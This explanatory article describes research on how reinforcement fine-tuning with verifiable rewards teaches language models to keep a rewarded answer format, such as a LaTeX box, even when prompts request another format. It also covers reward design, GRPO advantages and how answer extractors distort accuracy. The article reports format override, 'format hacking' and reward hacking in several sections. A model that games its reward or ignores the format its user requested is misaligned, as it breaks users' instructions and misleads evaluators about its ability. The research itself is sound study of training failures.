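# How reinforcement fine-tuning can make a model keep a rewarded output format against instructions

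## How a reward for correct answers also rewards a format

Language models that learn mathematics by reinforcement usually learn to write the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX typesetting command that draws a box around its contents. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to box its answers to grade-school word problems. They then asked it to put the final answer after four hash marks, `####`, instead. Before the training, the model had put an answer there in about 95% of its responses. Afterwards, it often boxed the answer anyway. In the worst of five training runs, 1,038 of 1,319 responses contained a box and no answer after the hash marks. In the mildest run, the model followed the requested format slightly more often than before training, so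 the failure is common in this set-up but not certain.

The boxed answer may well be correct, but a script that reads the text after the hash marks will find nothing and either fail or return a blank. We can call this format override. The model uses the format an answer needed to earn reward in training (the rewarded format), even though the prompt asks for a different one (the requested format).

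### Sampling, scoring and finding the answer

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce worked solutions, while reinforcement fine-tuning trains it on its own attempts. Given a prompt, the model samples a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A program called the verifier then gives the response a numerical score, the reward. Each scored response is called a rollout, and the model, seen as a probability distribution over possible responses, is called the policy. An update changes the policy to make rollouts with higher rewards more likely and the others less likely. The updated policy then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. Chang and colleagues ran 100 updates, each with 32 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, for a total of 25,600 rollouts.

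Training a model with rewards from a program that checks its answers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The company DeepSeek made the method widely known with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how it trained a reasoning model. DeepSeek chose fixed rules over a neural network to judge answers because its developers had observed that models learn to exploit neural judges in large-scale training. Commercial fine-tuning can work the same way. OpenAI's developer documentation lists a grader that compares a string with a reference string and another that runs a Python script on the output.

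To check a response against a fixed rule, a program first needs an answer extractor, a piece of code that picks the answer out of the text. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, gives the example of a rollout that ends with "so the total is 42 dollars", where a person sees the answer at once. The obvious rule for a program is to take the last number in the response, but this can miss a correct answer or give credit for work the model didn't do. Chang and colleagues found both errors when they looked at responses on which their extractors disagreed. In two responses, the model had declared a correct answer and then repeated a quantity from the question, which the rule took instead. In another, the rule gave credit for a constant at the end of an expression the model had never evaluated.

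Verma encountered a more serious version of the problem. A test cut off a Qwen3 model's responses after 512 tokens, before it had written its boxed answer, and a fallback rule extracted an intermediate number instead. This made the trained model look broken. With a longer limit, thinking mode off and an extractor that read only the box, the trained model scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5% before training. Verma attributes the difference to noise.

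Verma's remedy is to require the answer in a fixed slot and not to guess when the slot is missing. Answers should be compared by value, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. This is sound engineering, but it also makes the reward depend on format, because a correct answer outside the slot earns nothing.

Extractors differ in how strict they are. Verma's code returns no answer unless the response holds exactly one box. Chang and colleagues' training program searched only the last 300 characters and compared strings exactly, so 12.0 did not match 12. More lenient extractors read several formats. The sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the last box if there is one, and otherwise looks for text after "final answer" or "answer". The evaluator in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) is even more lenient.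 It accepts a box without braces, strips code fences and searches wordy responses for the first complete list, but it still counts an answer it cannot extract as wrong.

Chang and colleagues write measured accuracy as q × u, where q is the share of responses from which the extractor gets any answer and u is the share of those answers that are correct. A model that starts with q = 0.6 and u = 0.75 scores 0.45. If training raises q to 1 and leaves u unchanged, the score rises to 0.75, but the model may be no better at arithmetic than before.

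### Three ways for format to enter the reward

The extractor can reward a format without a separate format reward. Chang and colleagues gave each response a reward of 1 if the program found the right answer in the rewarded format and 0 otherwise, with no separate term for format. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) likewise reports that models trained with only an accuracy reward and well-designed prompts quickly learned the desired format.

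Many designers nevertheless add a bonus for format. The reward in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) is 1.0 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for a well-formatted response. DeepSeek gave accuracy and format equal weight. Its format reward covered the tags around the model's reasoning, but its accuracy check for mathematics also required the answer in a set place, such as a box, so format affected the total reward twice. The textbook's sample code gives a large bonus, 0.3 for any final answer that the extractor can read and 0.2 for the word "Step" or "Therefore", so a wrong answer that meets both conditions still gets 0.5.

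The remaining option is to make format a condition for any reward. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's account of its first reasoning model, a mathematics response without the required tags and box gets 0, and grading stops. A response in the right format gets 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes a reward for agents that have to produce files, which uses format only as a condition. It multiplies the quality score by one if the file is valid and by zero if it is not, so an agent that writes plain text into a file with a Word extension earns nothing, however good the text.

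| Reward design | Correct, in the format | Correct, outside it | Wrong, in the format | Wrong, outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor only (Chang and colleagues) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate bonus (*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Condition (*Magistral*, before adjustments for length and language) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The column for correct answers outside the format is the most relevant to format override. Under the bonus design, such an answer loses a tenth of a point, as long as the parser can find it. It loses the full reward under both other designs, the one that makes format an explicit condition and the one that has no format term.

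### One group of eight rollouts

How hard a zero pushes depends on the other rollouts for the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's model and the experiments of Chang and colleagues, turns each reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Each update adjusts the model to increase the product of the advantage and the ratio of the rollout's new probability to its old one, with a limit on how much a single update can gain from changing that ratio. The update therefore makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

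Take eight rollouts for one problem, under an extractor that reads only the box. Three are correct and boxed, two are correct but unboxed, and three are wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.375, and their standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each correct boxed rollout gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29. Each of the others gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, about −0.77. (Some programs compute the standard deviation with n − 1 in place of n, which would give +1.21 and −0.72.)

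The two correct unboxed rollouts get the same negative advantage as the three wrong ones, so the update doesn't distinguish a sound solution with its answer in the wrong place from a miscalculation. If the extractor had also read answers in plain text, five rollouts would have earned a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.77, compared with −1.29 for the three wrong ones. The update would then have raised the probability of the two unboxed solutions instead of lowering it.

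If all eight rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the group contributes nothing, because every reward equals the mean. Training therefore presumably pushes the model toward the box most strongly while it still mixes formats.

When Chang and colleagues trained for boxed answers, every training prompt also asked for a box. A model that follows the prompt's format instructions and a model that boxes every answer regardless would have earned the same rewards, so the training gave no advantage to the model that follows instructions. The two would behave differently only when a prompt asked for another format.

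### The KL penalty, pass@1 and best@k

The objective can include a KL penalty, which discourages any change that moves the policy away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *DeepSeek-R1* estimates the divergence for each rollout as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the rollout's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. For a response that is twice as likely under the current policy as under the reference model, it is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1, or about 0.19.

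In practice the penalty is often weak or absent. DeepSeek gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference moved along with the model. Mistral's developers dropped it, arguing that the policy diverges substantially anyway and that a second copy of the model uses computing power. Chang and colleagues also switched it off, so no penalty kept the model close to its original behavior in their runs. Even a strong penalty might have protected instruction-following only indirectly, because it measures distance from the reference model on training prompts, which all asked for a boxed answer.

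Pass@1 is the chance that one rollout succeeds. Best@k, which some papers call pass@k, is the share of prompts on which at least one of k rollouts succeeds. If c of N saved rollouts for a prompt succeed, the standard estimate of best@k for that prompt is 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. In the group of eight above, three rollouts succeed under the strict extractor, so pass@1 is 0.375 and best@4 is 1 − 5/70, about 0.93.

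Average accuracy and best@k can move in opposite directions. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to the same Qwen model and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 76.2%, while best@64 fell from 95.2% to 92.2%. The trained model was right more often, but it failed all 64 tries on more problems. For questions about format, best@k helps distinguish a rare behaviour from an absent one. If a model follows a format request in 5% of its rollouts, and the rollouts are independent, it has about a 96% chance of following the request at least once in 64 tries.

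### Overfitting, over-optimization or reward hacking

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes two ways good training numbers can mislead. In overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. In over-optimization, the model does improve on the measured objective, but that objective diverges from what people wanted. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Lee and colleagues describe outputs of this kind, which are poor or nonsensical but score highly because the reward is imperfect.

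Format override looks most like over-optimization. The boxed-trained models of Chang and colleagues gave a boxed answer on more than 99% of unseen test questions when the prompt asked for one, so they had not merely memorised examples. The measured objective, a correct answer in a box, differs from the real one, a correct answer where the user wants it. The fit is imperfect because in Lambert's typical case the model exploits the errors of a learned judge, whereas here the verifier rewarded only correct answers. Format override is also partly overfitting in a looser sense, since the training prompts were too narrow for the requests that came later.

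The basic case is harder to describe as reward hacking, because a correct boxed answer to a prompt that asked for a box is exactly what the designers wanted. Chang and colleagues write that correct formatting "need not constitute reward hacking". The term fits better where format earns points on its own, as with the wrong answer that earns 0.5 for its format.

The failure does not seem to have a settled name yet. Chang and colleagues use the phrase "learned reporting preference", which describes the tendency to use a format rather than the violation of instructions that can result.

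Five explanations are possible, and several can be true at once. Training may teach the model a preference for the rewarded format that competes with the current request, which Chang and colleagues tested by pairing each training format with each prompt format. Much of the measured effect may come from the answer extractor, since *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) found that, outside their training domain, models put a box in 58.3% of their readable multiple-choice outputs after reinforcement learning, compared with 26.6% for their base models. Reinforcement learning may narrow a model to one of the formats it already used, a loss of variety similar to the fall in best@64. The model may be hacking the reward, because a format is easier to get right than an answer. Finally, long reasoning may make the model worse at following instructions in general, whichever format earned the reward.

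## The case that training teaches a format preference

If every training prompt asks for a boxed answer, a policy that follows format requests earns no more reward than one that always boxes its answer. The case that training teaches a format preference starts from this comparison.

In symbols, training tries to raise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)], with y sampled from π(· | x, "answer in a box")

where x is a question, y a response and r the reward. The policy's responses to the same question with "answer after ####" don't appear anywhere in J, so they can change in any direction without changing the score. Suppose both policies solve 90% of problems. Both score 0.9. If half of the prompts had asked for hash marks, and the verifier had read whichever format the prompt requested, the first policy would still score 0.9 and the second only 0.45. (Varying the prompts in this way is one of the proposed remedies.)

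The argument shows that the reward doesn't protect obedience to format requests, but not that training damages it. A model that follows these requests at the start might continue to do so. There is reason to expect some damage, though, because the same weights process both prompts, which differ only in their last few words. An update that makes a box more likely after one prompt will probably make it more likely after the other too, but how much more has to be measured.

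### Training in one format and testing in both

Chang and colleagues used a crossed design. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer after hash marks and another to answer in a box, then tested each copy with each format requested. They repeated this with five seeds, numbers that fix the random choices in a run (here, the order of the questions and the sampling of rollouts). All ten runs started from the same weights and used the same 7,377 training questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The test used 1,319 other questions from GSM8K. The untrained model took the same test in both formats to show what it could do before reinforcement learning.

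The main measure was whether a response contained an answer in the requested format, whether or not the answer was correct, so a model that became worse at arithmetic would not count as disobedient. The measure was also lenient, because a response that gave its answer both after the hash marks and in a box counted as following the request for hash marks.

Three of the four combinations of trained and requested format had high compliance in every run. When the prompt requested a box, at least 99.5% of responses from both kinds of trained model contained one. When it requested hash marks, the models trained on hash marks complied in at least 99.7% of responses. Problems arose when the prompt asked the models trained on boxes for hash marks. The initial model had complied with that request in 95.45% of its responses.

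| Model, asked for `####` | Change in compliance (points) | Answer only after `####` | Answer only in a box | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1,197 | 31 | 62 | 29 |
| Boxed training, seed 83 | −35.33 | 75 | 523 | 718 | 3 |
| Boxed training, seed 84 | −69.83 | 101 | 980 | 237 | 1 |
| Boxed training, seed 85 | +2.50 | 1,244 | 26 | 48 | 1 |
| Boxed training, seed 86 | −35.94 | 367 | 530 | 418 | 4 |
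| Boxed training, seed 87 | −74.37 | 48 | 1,038 | 230 | 3 |

In the four runs that got worse, 3,082 responses failed the request by giving no answer after hash marks, but 3,071 of those gave one in a box. Before training, about half of the 60 failures had an answer in neither place. So boxed training led the model to put its answer in the wrong place, but it didn't make its formatting worse in general, since responses with no marked answer nearly disappeared.

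The column for responses with both formats suggests that the preference is stronger than the compliance figures imply. Compliance was near 60% in both seed 83 and seed 86, but the share of responses containing a box was 94% in seed 83 and 72% in seed 86, compared with 7% before training. Many of seed 83's compliant responses boxed the answer and then also wrote it after the hash marks. A script that looks for the marks could still find the answer in these responses, but they would not satisfy a user who wanted only the requested format.

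Chang and colleagues compute a difference of differences for each seed. They take the advantage of hash training over boxed training when the prompt requests hash marks, and subtract the same difference when the prompt requests a box. A result near zero would mean that both kinds of training left the model equally able to switch between formats. For seed 87, the result is (99.92 − 21.08) − (99.92 − 99.77), or about 78.7 points. The other seeds give 39.8, 74.3, 2.0 and 40.6, and the mean across all five is 47.1.

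### Why one seed escaped

Seed 85 is the awkward case, and also, I think it is fair to say, the most instructive one.

When the prompt requested a box, the models from seeds 85 and 87 each boxed an answer in 1,316 of 1,319 responses. When it requested hash marks, the seed 85 model complied 98% of the time and the seed 87 model 21%. These behaviors are close to the two policies in the opening argument, and a developer who tested only in the trained format could not have known which one a run had produced.

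The argument also makes the variation between the two runs less surprising. If the reward doesn't constrain a behavior, chance differences in question order and sampling can determine it. Nobody has traced what differed inside the two runs, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Five seeds are too few to say how often the failure occurs. If we treat them as random draws, four failures in five are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%. But Chang and colleagues chose seeds 86 and 87 before running them and reported all five runs, so they didn't select the bad runs afterwards. They describe the conflict as a possible outcome of this recipe.

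### The effect ran in one direction

The two-policies argument applies equally to training on hash marks, which should leave the model just as free to ignore a request for a box. But when the prompt requested a box, the models trained on hash marks gave between 1,313 and 1,318 boxed answers out of 1,319 in each of the five seeds, and no response contained an answer after hash marks.

A likely reason is that the box was already the model's default for mathematics. The table shows that even before training, the model put a box in 93 of its responses to prompts that requested hash marks, and it never used hash marks when asked for a box. Boxed training would then have strengthened this tendency, while hash training would have had to work against it. On this account, the reward taught the model a preference partly by amplifying an existing one, which overlaps with the explanation that reinforcement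 learning narrows a model to one of its existing formats.

### Other wordings and harder problems

A model might disobey one wording of an instruction but obey a slightly different one, so Chang and colleagues wrote two paraphrases of the original request and tested all the models on a fixed sample of 300 questions. The original request read "Let's think step by step and output the final answer after '####'." One of the paraphrases ended "Give the final answer after '####'."

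The initial model complied with the original request in 96.0% of responses and with the two paraphrases in 86.7% and 84.3%, so each wording needs its own baseline. Relative to those baselines, boxed training lowered compliance by an average of 41.5 points on the original and by 34.3 and 41.1 points on the paraphrases. Compliance fell for the same four seeds under every wording, while for seed 85 it rose by 2 points on the original and by more than 10 on each paraphrase.

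The size of the loss was less stable. In seed 84 it shrank from 71 points to 41 under the first paraphrase, while in seed 83 it grew from 33 to 53 under the second. The failure occurs with more than one wording, but a single prompt gives a poor estimate of its size. All three wordings are short requests with the same structure, so the results don't show what would happen with an emphatic instruction, a worked example or a request placed at the start of a long conversation.

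The seed-83 models had trained only on word problems, but they were also tested on MATH-500, the set of competition problems. When asked to put the answer after the hash marks, the initial model did so in 63.4% of responses. Boxed training lowered this to 48.6%, and hash training raised it to 99.4%. The preference carried over to unfamiliar problems, though the drop from boxed training was smaller than on word problems and began from a lower rate.

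Hash training also made the model more likely to write only digits after the hash marks when the correct answer had another form, an effect that compliance rates don't measure. GSM8K answers are almost all whole numbers, but 180 of the 500 competition problems have other kinds of answers, such as negative numbers, fractions or algebraic expressions. On those 180, the initial model wrote a bare string of digits after the hash marks in 3 responses. After hash training it did so in 159, and the number of correct answers after the marks fell from 87 to 13. In one response, the model derived −50, boxed it, and then wrote 50 after the hash marks. In another, it boxed the complex number 6 + 9i and then wrote 69.

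The two-policies argument seems to apply here too, at a finer scale. On the training questions, "write the answer after the marks" and "write a plain whole number after the marks" earn nearly the same reward, and the model seems to have learned something close to the second, narrower rule. Chang and colleagues grouped the problems this way only after seeing the responses, and only for one seed, so the pattern needs a planned test. If the pattern holds, a rewarded format includes the kind of answer that usually follows the marks as well as the marks themselves.

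### Changing only the marker

The crossed experiment shows that obedience fell after boxed training, but reinforcement learning changes many things at once. To isolate the marker's effect, Chang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They prepared two sets of 7,377 worked solutions, identical byte for byte except for the final marker, which was `####` in one set and a box in the other. The training prompts contained only the question, with no format instruction.

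They measured the resulting preference as

D = (accuracy when asked for and graded on `####`) − (accuracy when asked for and graded on a box)

The initial model strongly preferred the box, with D at −55.9 points. Averaged over three seeds, training on the solutions with hash marks moved D to +53.5, while training on the boxed solutions left it at −55.4. The difference between the two sets varied by only one point across seeds.

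The individual scores are more extreme than the averages. After training on hash marks, the model was asked for boxed answers and gave no correct answer in a box in 2,000 responses per seed. After training on boxes, it gave two correct answers after hash marks in one seed and none in the other two. More lenient grading of the same responses found correct answers in more than half of them. Format override was therefore almost total, this time in both directions.

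So a change of marker is enough to create a preference, and even a strong default can be reversed.

 

The control is limited as evidence about reinforcement learning because it used supervised training, in which a model learns from supplied solutions rather than from its own attempts. The supervised prompts also contained no format request, so the model had no chance to connect the marker with an instruction. Training also lowered accuracy under the lenient reading from about 70% to 55% in both sets.

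### Changing only the reward

In a second control, Chang and colleagues tested whether the gain in accuracy depends on the format condition in the reward. They repeated their reinforcement learning with a reward that still required a correct answer but no longer required it to follow the hash marks. They measured the gain with a program that accepted answers only after the marks.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gain fell from 62.7 points to 7.3, averaged over three seeds, when the reward no longer required a marker. For SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, it fell from 31.2 points to −0.8 over two seeds. The Qwen runs without the requirement varied widely, from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 22. Still, most of the improvement in this measure came from rewarding the model only when it used a marker.

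For one seed of SmolLM2, Chang and colleagues also ran the full crossed test, with both training formats and both requests. The difference of differences was +64.1 points when the reward required the marker and −6.5 when it required only a correct answer. This is the most direct evidence that the format condition in a reward creates a format preference. However, before training, SmolLM2 followed requests for hash marks only 29% of the time and requests for boxes 17% of the time. The comparison therefore shows the reward creating a preference in a model that already rarely followed either request. They did not run this control on the 7-billion-parameter model, which did follow format requests before training and followed them less afterward.

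### How much a format's familiarity matters

How much a model learns about a format depends on how well it already produces it. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 69.1 points in accuracy when hash marks were both the requested and the rewarded format, but only 6.9 when a box was. Both runs ended near 76% on the validation questions, but the hash-mark run started at 7% and the box run at 69%, because the model could already box an answer and seldom wrote one after hash marks. SmolLM2 handled neither format well at first and gained about 30 points with each. The difference in gains between the two Qwen runs persisted when Chang and colleagues trained for 300 updates instead of 100, and when they replaced GRPO with Reinforce++.

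Training a model on a format it already uses reliably can still make it less likely to follow requests for another format. Before training, the larger Qwen model boxed 99.8% of its answers when asked to. In seed 83, boxed training raised its accuracy on boxed answers by only 0.6 points but lowered its compliance with requests for hash marks by 35 points.

### OLMo-2 with JSON and XML

The effect nearly disappeared in one experiment. Chang and colleagues used OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an open model from a different family, and replaced the box and hash marks with JSON and XML, two common ways of labeling data in a text file. They chose these formats before training because the model already followed requests for them on the test questions, 97.4% of the time for JSON and 98.4% for XML. They trained the model for 100 updates with each format, using three seeds, and tested every resulting model with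 requests for both formats.

The difference-in-differences estimates were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 points. Models trained on JSON followed requests for XML slightly more often than before training, as did models trained on XML when asked for JSON. Compliance started above 97%, so a large fall would have been easy to see.

This result limits the case considerably. The two-policies argument applies to OLMo-2 as much as to Qwen, since a policy that always wrote JSON would have earned full reward in the JSON runs. The argument shows how training could produce format override, but it did not do so in OLMo-2.

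Chang and colleagues suggest that interference is not inevitable when a model already handles the interface well. That may be only part of the answer, because before training Qwen complied with the two requests 95% and nearly 100% of the time, rates not very different from OLMo-2's. Perhaps it matters more that one format was Qwen's default and intruded on the other even before training. Perhaps a structure such as JSON, which the model has to open early and close correctly, depends more on the prompt than a marker at the end of a solution does. Or OLMo-2 may be more robust. The experiment changed the model and the formats together, so it can't separate these possibilities. Training Qwen on JSON and XML, or running the full crossed test on OLMo-2 with boxes and hash marks, would help.

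### When the training prompts ask for both formats

The training runs described so far each used a single format. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a failure from runs that mixed two. They propose having an AI agent select or write a reward function for each question, and the failure appeared with the simpler rewards they used for comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of mathematics, code, translation and conversation. The mathematics included 1,500 questions from GSM8K, with instructions to put the answer after hash marks, and 1,500 from MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 is drawn, with instructions to put it in a box.

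Three of the trained policies scored 0.00 on GSM8K, although the model had scored 31.99 before training. Their scores on MATH rose from 19.8 to 35.8, 67.0 and 72.6. Feng and colleagues inspected the outputs by hand and found that the policies now used the MATH format for everything. A policy that solves competition problems has not forgotten grade-school arithmetic, so the zeros are almost useless as a measure of mathematical ability.

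The rewards in these runs came from learned reward models, neural networks that score how good a response looks. No program checked where the answer was, so the runs were not RLVR. The opening argument still applies in a modified form. A policy that follows format requests would answer these prompts differently from one that always boxes, but the rewards for the two apparently did not differ, or not by enough to matter. In a run with the same data and a rule that matched the numerical answer, the model reached 95.3 on GSM8K. Varied prompts seem to help only when the reward depends on the format each prompt requests.

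This evidence is weaker than that from the crossed experiment because Feng and colleagues don't report how many responses were boxed or any results from repeated seeds, and they diagnose the failure only for Qwen3-8B. Training with the same reward models lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 60.5 to between 1 and 16, but training with the rule-based reward also lowered it, to 42.4, so something besides format may have gone wrong. Feng and colleagues call the Qwen3 failure "format hacking", a label that belongs with the reward-hacking explanation.

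### Requests that go against training conventions

All of these experiments used small open models. Outsiders usually can't compare a large commercial model before and after a training stage, but they can test whether it obeys requests that its training probably discouraged. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse IFEval*, built a benchmark for this. They listed conventions common in the example answers that companies use for supervised fine-tuning, such as commenting code and arranging advice in lists, and turned each into an instruction to do the opposite.

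The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, across eight types of instruction. Some types have little to do with format, such as giving deliberately wrong answers or noticing that a multiple-choice question has no correct option. The type closest to format override is "counter-conventional formatting", which includes a request for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without multiple paragraphs, numbers or bullets. Language models grade the responses. Their grades agreed with human experts 98% of the time after the researchers tuned the choice of judge and its instructions for each type.

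Their published table covers models from 2025, so it doesn't describe the best systems of late 2026. These are some of the English scores.

| Model | All eight types | Counter-conventional formatting | Code without comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 75.7 | 68.4 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 73.7 | 72.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 67.2 | 47.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 54.2 | 57.9 | 79.7 |
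| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 50.0 | 29.3 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (instruct) | 40.3 | 21.7 | 85.4 |

Even the best models in the table failed more than a quarter of the formatting requests, and some failed most of them. Some conventions were harder to override than others. The instruct version of Qwen3-235B had the lowest formatting score of these six models but the highest score for leaving comments out of code. A general inability to follow instructions would not produce that pattern. The formatting score is based on only 41 questions per language, so a ten-point gap is about four questions.

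Ordinary tests of instruction following can miss the problem. The same Qwen model ranked fifth among the models compared on IFEval, a standard benchmark of instructions that a program can check, but at least eight places lower on the reversed instructions. Zhang and colleagues also found that Qwen3 models did better with their thinking mode on. They suggest that a model can use the extra text to plan an unusual format and check a draft against it. This finding complicates the idea that long reasoning generally weakens instruction following. In their earlier preprint, *Inverse IFEval* (2025), four of five models approached or passed a score of 90 when the best of 32 attempts was counted, so the models could fulfill most of the requests.

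The error examples in the preprint show that a model can keep a default format despite an explicit ban. Claude 4 Opus, asked to describe trip planning without using lists or segments, avoided lists but wrote separate paragraphs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was told to describe 23 high-protein foods and "strictly avoid using bullet point format", but it wrote a numbered list. The researchers counted this as a failure, although a literal reader might accept a numbered list.

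The benchmark is only suggestive evidence about reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to supervised examples, and they had no versions of the commercial models from before each training stage. So a low score could reflect a preference from supervised training, from reinforcement learning or from internet text, where advice often comes in lists. The benchmark also assumes all models share the same conventions. ByteDance researchers helped create it, and ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists it among the tests for a newer family of models.

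A later benchmark, *ReFormBench* (2026), avoids assuming that models share the same conventions. It records how each model answers a question when the prompt sets no format, then tells the model to use a different format from its default. This is closer to the crossed experiment because it measures compliance against each model's own default. It still can't identify which stage of training produced that default, which would require checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

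## The case that the answer extractor creates much of the effect

If a test checks only one place for answers and a model writes them in another, the score falls even when every answer is right. Much of the apparent damage and much of the apparent progress from reinforcement fine-tuning could therefore come from the measurement.

Chang and colleagues use the formula q × u for measured accuracy, where q is the share of responses the extractor reads and u is the share of those that are correct. A score can collapse because q falls, even if u stays the same. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems and puts 95% of its answers after the hash marks, as requested. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to be in the requested place, it scores 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. After boxed training, the model gives the same answers but puts only 20% of them after the marks, so its score falls to 0.2 × 0.9,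 or 18%.

The real results from seed 83 of the crossed experiment are similar but less extreme. When the prompt requested hash marks, boxed training lowered accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.7% to 56.4%. The whole fall came from extraction, since q fell from 84.1% to 60.0% while u rose slightly, from 92.4% to 93.9%.

Even the starting value of q was too low. Before training, 95% of responses had an answer after the marks, but the extractor missed 150 of these answers because they began with a currency symbol, so those responses scored zero even though they had followed the request.

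The formula describes a score without explaining it, because u covers only the answers the extractor finds. If a model kept the requested format mainly for easy problems, u would rise even though the model had learned nothing. A better check is to rescore the same responses with an extractor that accepts several formats.

### Scoring the same responses twice

Chang and colleagues did the second scoring with Math-Verify, an open-source program that searches the whole response for an answer and checks whether it is mathematically equal to the reference answer. They then calculated the difference of differences for accuracy, as they had for compliance.

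| Seed | Requested format present | Accuracy, strict extractor | Accuracy, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 39.8 | 35.2 | −1.0 |
| 84 | 74.3 | 71.8 | 0.2 |
| 85 | 2.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 86 | 40.6 | 35.6 | −0.9 |
| 87 | 78.7 | 73.4 | 1.1 |
| Mean | 47.1 | 42.7 | −0.2 |

The 43-point effect on accuracy almost disappears when the extractor accepts answers in any format. So on these problems, boxed training changed where the model wrote its answers but had little effect on whether they were right.

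The first column, though, counts responses with an answer in the requested format, right or wrong, so it doesn't depend on how strictly anyone grades the mathematics. Although the extractor accounts for the lost accuracy, it doesn't explain why the model follows the format instruction less often.

Training that rewarded boxed answers had a similar effect on MATH-500. When the prompt requested hash marks, accuracy fell by 10.4 points under a strict extractor but rose by 0.8 points under Math-Verify. The strict extractor marked 89 problems as right before training and wrong afterward. In 72 of them, the trained model's response had the correct answer in a box.

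### Gains that depend on the extractor

An extractor that accepts only one answer format can inflate a measured improvement. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer after hash marks, and its strict accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 11.1% to 75.4%. With a lenient extractor, which took the last number in the response if it found nothing after the marks, the starting accuracy was 70.7% and the gain was only 4.6 points. Rewording the prompt raised the untrained model's strict accuracy to 54.4% and left its lenient accuracy at 70.7%.

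An arithmetic test on 500 new expressions, each with two to four operations, gave a starker result. The untrained model scored 11.4% under the strict extractor and 98.0% under Math-Verify. After training, it scored 98.4% under both. Someone who saw only the strict scores would think training had taught the model arithmetic.

Lenient extractors make mistakes too, so Chang and colleagues had people grade 625 responses. Two graders, neither an author, first saw only the question and the response and recorded which answer, if any, the response committed to. They finalized those judgments before seeing the reference answer. A third person settled disagreements without knowing which model had written the response.

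| Model and test, hash marks rewarded and requested | Gain, strict extractor | Gain, human grading |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 64.3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, GSM8K | 31.3 | 2.4 to 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 (three seeds) | 8.5 | −9.7 to −6.6 |

The ranges reflect only the cases that the graders left unresolved, and sampling error is much larger. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 95% interval for the human-graded gain runs from −27 to +30 points, and the other two intervals also include zero. The grading therefore doesn't establish whether any of these models became better or worse at mathematics. It does show that the strict extractor overstated the change, because the interval for the gap between the extractor-scored and human-graded gains lies above zero in all three settings. In the first setting, the gap is at least 34 points.

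The graders did not evaluate the crossed runs on GSM8K, so the near-zero effects in the earlier table are based only on Math-Verify, which makes errors of its own. In one case, it extracted 3 from responses whose final answer was −3.5.

Some improvement remains under a different extractor. OLMo-2 gained 3.5 to 4.4 points across three seeds when scored with Math-Verify, compared with about 20 under the strict extractor. When the model already used the rewarded format, the choice of extractor made little difference. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained to box its answers to competition problems, gained 2.2, 1.4 and 0.0 points over three seeds under a strict extractor and 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4 under a lenient one.

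The choice of extractor can also affect whether training seems to have widened or narrowed the set of problems a model can solve. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, best@256 rose from 95.3% to 98.6% under the strict extractor. Under Math-Verify, it fell from 99.2% to 98.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### How much of a released model's gain is format

In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies in seven papers on reinforcement learning with official figures for the same models. Most of the papers' figures were lower, which makes the later gains look larger. They named answer format and parsing among the causes of the lower figures.

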